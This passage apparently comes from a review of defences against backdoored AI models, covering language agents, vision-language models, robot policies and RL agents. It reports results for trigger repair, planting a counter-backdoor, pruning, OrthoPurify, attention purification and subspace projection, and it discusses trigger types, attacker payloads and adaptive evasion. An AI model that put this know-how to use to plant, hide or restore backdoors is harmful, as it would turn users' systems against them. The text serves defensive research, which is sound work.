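|---|---|---|---|---|
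| BadVLA | 94.0% | 0% | 91.8% | 92.2% |
| GoBA | 95.0% | 0.4% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| DropVLA | 94.0% | 0% | 94.4% | 95.5% |

After the repair, the trigger made almost no difference, even for GoBA, which redirects the robot to the attacker's goal. The defender doesn't need to know that goal, because the second part of the formula returns the robot to the user's task whatever it was doing before.

It does need scenes that contain the trigger, so the defender must first identify the trigger. A detector's alarm would not be enough, because it shows only that a run was abnormal, not which box, patch or word caused it. A defender who guessed wrong would train the robot to ignore a harmless object, much as the adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* targeted imitations of the trigger. The repair study also doesn't report whether its method works against a trigger of another size or colour, or against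 a second backdoor in the same model.

### Planting a second backdoor to remove the first

Some defenders try to remove an unknown backdoor by planting a known one on top of it and then training the model to ignore the known trigger. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang and colleagues ran 115 experiments with this method on a tool-using agent with 8 billion parameters.

Planting the second backdoor erased the first in about 56% of experiments. In 19 others, the first trigger survived but set off the defender's payload, and in 15 the attacker's payload survived. The defender then removed most of the surviving backdoors by training the agent to continue the user's task when it met the known trigger. The attacker's success rate was below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. When the agent was instead trained to announce the trigger and refuse the harmful action, the rate was below 5%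 in 14 of 18 runs.

An attacker can make the method less reliable by planting several backdoors together. When an agent had two to four of the attacker's backdoors, planting the defender's backdoor erased only about 36% of them. The later clean-up still worked in 19 of 21 cases.

The success may depend on how alike the two backdoors were. The researchers built both from the same kind of records, in which the agent first announces that it has detected a trigger and then carries out a "hardcoded" task. Training the agent to drop this routine for one trigger could easily affect how it responds to the other. The first step alone always disabled the original attack when both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names, and so shared an announcement. A real attacker has no reason to make the agent announce anything, so a defender's backdoor might resemble the hidden one much less.

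The repair also left traces. In one repaired agent, the researchers found that words related to the original trigger were still among those the middle layers favoured when the trigger appeared, although the agent behaved normally. It is an open question whether an attacker could use those traces to restore the backdoor with a little more training.

### Cutting out neurons or directions

A defender can also try to find and delete the part of the model that holds the backdoor. Fine-Pruning, an older method, assumes that neurons serving only the backdoor stay inactive on clean inputs. It removes the inactive neurons and then fine-tunes the model to repair any damage. This should work well against an edit like Lazarus, which takes over dormant neurons, but a backdoor from ordinary training may use neurons that the model also needs for normal tasks.

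In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared pruning with their own method, OrthoPurify, on models that describe images or answer questions about them. The backdoors made the model output a fixed sentence, either in place of its answer or inserted into it.

OrthoPurify begins, like the *Watch the Weights* monitor, with ΔW, the difference between the fine-tuned weights and the original ones. It finds the main directions of this change, meaning the patterns in a layer's input to which the changed weights respond most strongly. To learn which directions are normal, the defender briefly fine-tunes the original model on clean data. In the main tests, eight updates with 64 clean examples were enough. Most directions in the suspect model lay within 30 degrees of those from clean training, but one typically lay more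 than 70 degrees away. The researchers call such a direction hijacked, because the backdoor seems to have taken it over from the normal task. The method collects every direction more than 50 degrees away in a matrix D and removes the part of the change that lies along them:

W(repaired) = W(suspect) − ΔW D Dᵀ

The table gives the attack success rates for LLaVA-1.5, one of the two models, on image descriptions.

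| Attack | No defence | Clean fine-tuning | Fine-Pruning | OrthoPurify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet (visible patch) | 99.4% | 98.4% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Blended (pattern over the whole image) | 97.9% | 93.2% | 86.9% | 0% |
| WaNet (slight warping) | 98.6% | 96.3% | 52.3% | 0% |
| ISSBA (hidden pattern, different in each image) | 98.4% | 83.6% | 17.0% | 0% |
| TrojVLM (sentence inserted in the answer) | 100% | 96.1% | 3.7% | 0% |
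| VLOOD (sentence inserted in the answer) | 81.6% | 28.3% | 0.8% | 0% |

Pruning removed some backdoors but barely affected others, and which ones it removed depended on the model. On Qwen3-VL, the BadNet attack still worked 96.9% of the time after Fine-Pruning. Clean fine-tuning sometimes removed a backdoor only by badly damaging the model. In one test on Qwen3-VL, it cut the attack's success rate to 0.2% but lowered the model's score on ordinary questions from 83.6 to 8.7.

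OrthoPurify brought the attack success rate to zero in all 24 main tests, usually with little loss of normal performance. The largest drop in question answering was on LLaVA, from 70.2 to 61.4. OrthoPurify was slightly less effective when the attacker had altered the part of the model that processes images, reducing the attack success rate from 96.9% to 6.8%, compared with a false-alarm rate of 2.7% in a clean model.

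The researchers also tested OrthoPurify against an attacker who knew the method and penalised unusual directions while planting the backdoor. With the threshold lowered from 50 to 20 degrees, OrthoPurify still removed every backdoor that worked. When the attacker made the penalty stronger, the backdoor failed even without a defence.

However, a fixed sentence is much simpler than a redirected goal. A robot that goes for the wrong box uses the same reaching and grasping skills as in its normal tasks, so the attacker's task may share most of its directions with those tasks. Yang and colleagues did not test robots or other agents. The method also needs a trustworthy original model, so it can't remove a backdoor that came from poisoned pretraining text.

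### Cleaning the image instead of the model

Some methods leave the backdoor in the model and try to stop the trigger from activating it. In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied models that combine vision and language, and found that even strong changes to an image's pixels barely weakened the backdoors they tested. When they instead made the model spread its attention evenly over the image, the backdoor stopped working, although the trigger was still fully visible.

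They concluded that the trigger works by drawing attention away from the user's words. Their defence, CleanSight, therefore measures in the middle layers

(attention on the image) ÷ (attention on the user's text)

and compares the result with clean examples. If it is abnormal, CleanSight makes the later layers ignore the parts of the image that attract too much attention. In a comparison by Yang and colleagues, it stopped BadNet completely but left TrojVLM, which slips its sentence into an otherwise normal description, working 11.7% of the time.

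*When Attention Betrays* applies a related idea to robots with a method called Bera. It needs a set of successful clean runs for comparison and works as follows:

1. The model divides the camera image into small patches and represents each as a visual token, and Bera marks the tokens that differ most from those in the clean runs.
2. It keeps only the marked tokens that also attract unusual attention in the model's deeper layers.
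3. It hides those parts of the image, and a separate network fills them in using the surroundings.
4. The robot model receives the rebuilt image and chooses its movements from that.

In the main test, with a poisoning rate of 30%, a checkerboard covering 10% of the view made robots perform a dangerous movement, such as hitting a teddy bear or the table. Across four tasks with OpenVLA, Bera cut the attack success rate from 90–97% to 3–7%. With DexGraspVLA, another robot model, the attack success rate after Bera was 3–13%. Success on normal tasks fell by at most one trial in 30.

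Preventing the attack was easier than getting the robot to complete the user's task. With Bera, DexGraspVLA completed the task in 74% of triggered trials on average, compared with about 86% of trials without a trigger. With DeDe, the next best method, it completed the task in 34% of triggered trials.

A red bottle cap was harder to remove from the image than a checkerboard or a plain round block, apparently because it looked like it belonged in the scene. Defending against attacks like GoBA this way may therefore be difficult, since their trigger can be any household object. Removing the object from the image also leaves it on the table, where a robot that can't see it might knock it over.

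### Projecting observations onto a safe subspace

Bharti, Zhang and colleagues proved in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that cleaning the input can work under certain conditions. They treat each observation as a point in a space with D dimensions. Clean observations usually vary along far fewer than D directions. The defender lets the agent run for a while in an environment without triggers, estimates the "safe subspace" that its observations occupy, and then removes the part of each new observation that lies outside it. The agent acts on Po instead of o, where o is the observation and P is the projection onto the safe subspace.

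The central assumption is that the trigger lies outside the safe subspace. If the attacker adds a trigger t to a clean observation o, then

P(o + t) = Po + Pt = Po

because Pt is zero. The policy sees the same input with and without the trigger, and nobody has to identify the trigger or retrain the policy.

In practice, the defender has only an estimate of the safe subspace. The theorem guarantees that the cleaned policy's expected reward comes within ε of the best possible, even when triggers are present, if the number of clean interactions is of the order of

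D / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε²)

where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values later rewards. The defender must also start with a policy that works well when there is no trigger. The bound can be very large. With the common value γ = 0.99, the factor 1 / (1 − γ)⁴ alone is 100 million. The method needed far less than such worst cases suggest to perform well in the researchers' tests on two Atari games.

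Even an obvious trigger can break the central assumption. One LavaWorld trigger multiplies every number in the agent's observation by a constant. A linear subspace that contains an observation also contains every multiple of it, so the projection would leave this trigger unchanged.

### When the task needs the trigger

All these input-cleaning methods look for something out of place, so they can miss a trigger that is an ordinary word or file path. If a company's own name is the trigger, as in Hu and colleagues' experiment, it will appear throughout the clean examples the company collects, and a cleaning method will learn to treat it as normal.

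Deleting the trigger from the agent's input could make the task impossible. An agent can't set up a project in a folder without the folder's path, and a shopping agent can't buy sneakers if the word "sneakers" is deleted. A robot could probably manage without "carefully", but might handle a glass less gently.

Software could sometimes disguise the trigger instead. If the trigger is a folder name, the software could show the agent a neutral name and restore the real one before running the command, since the agent rarely needs to know what a folder is called. The defender would have to replace every folder name because they wouldn't know which one is the trigger. This wouldn't help with a trigger like "sneakers", because any substitute that preserved the meaning might also set off the backdoor.

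For such triggers, the defender has to leave the word in place and change how the model responds to it. *TMT*'s repair did this for DropVLA, whose trigger combined "carefully" with a red dot, and the repaired robot completed the user's task with "carefully" still in the instruction. But self-distillation needs a second version of the request that calls for the same actions without the trigger, such as "put the soup in the basket" for "carefully put the soup in the basket". A request for sneakers has no such version, because a request for any other product should lead to a different search. The defender would first have to suspect that sneakers were the problem, and then get examples of good sneaker purchases from a person or a model that is known to be clean.
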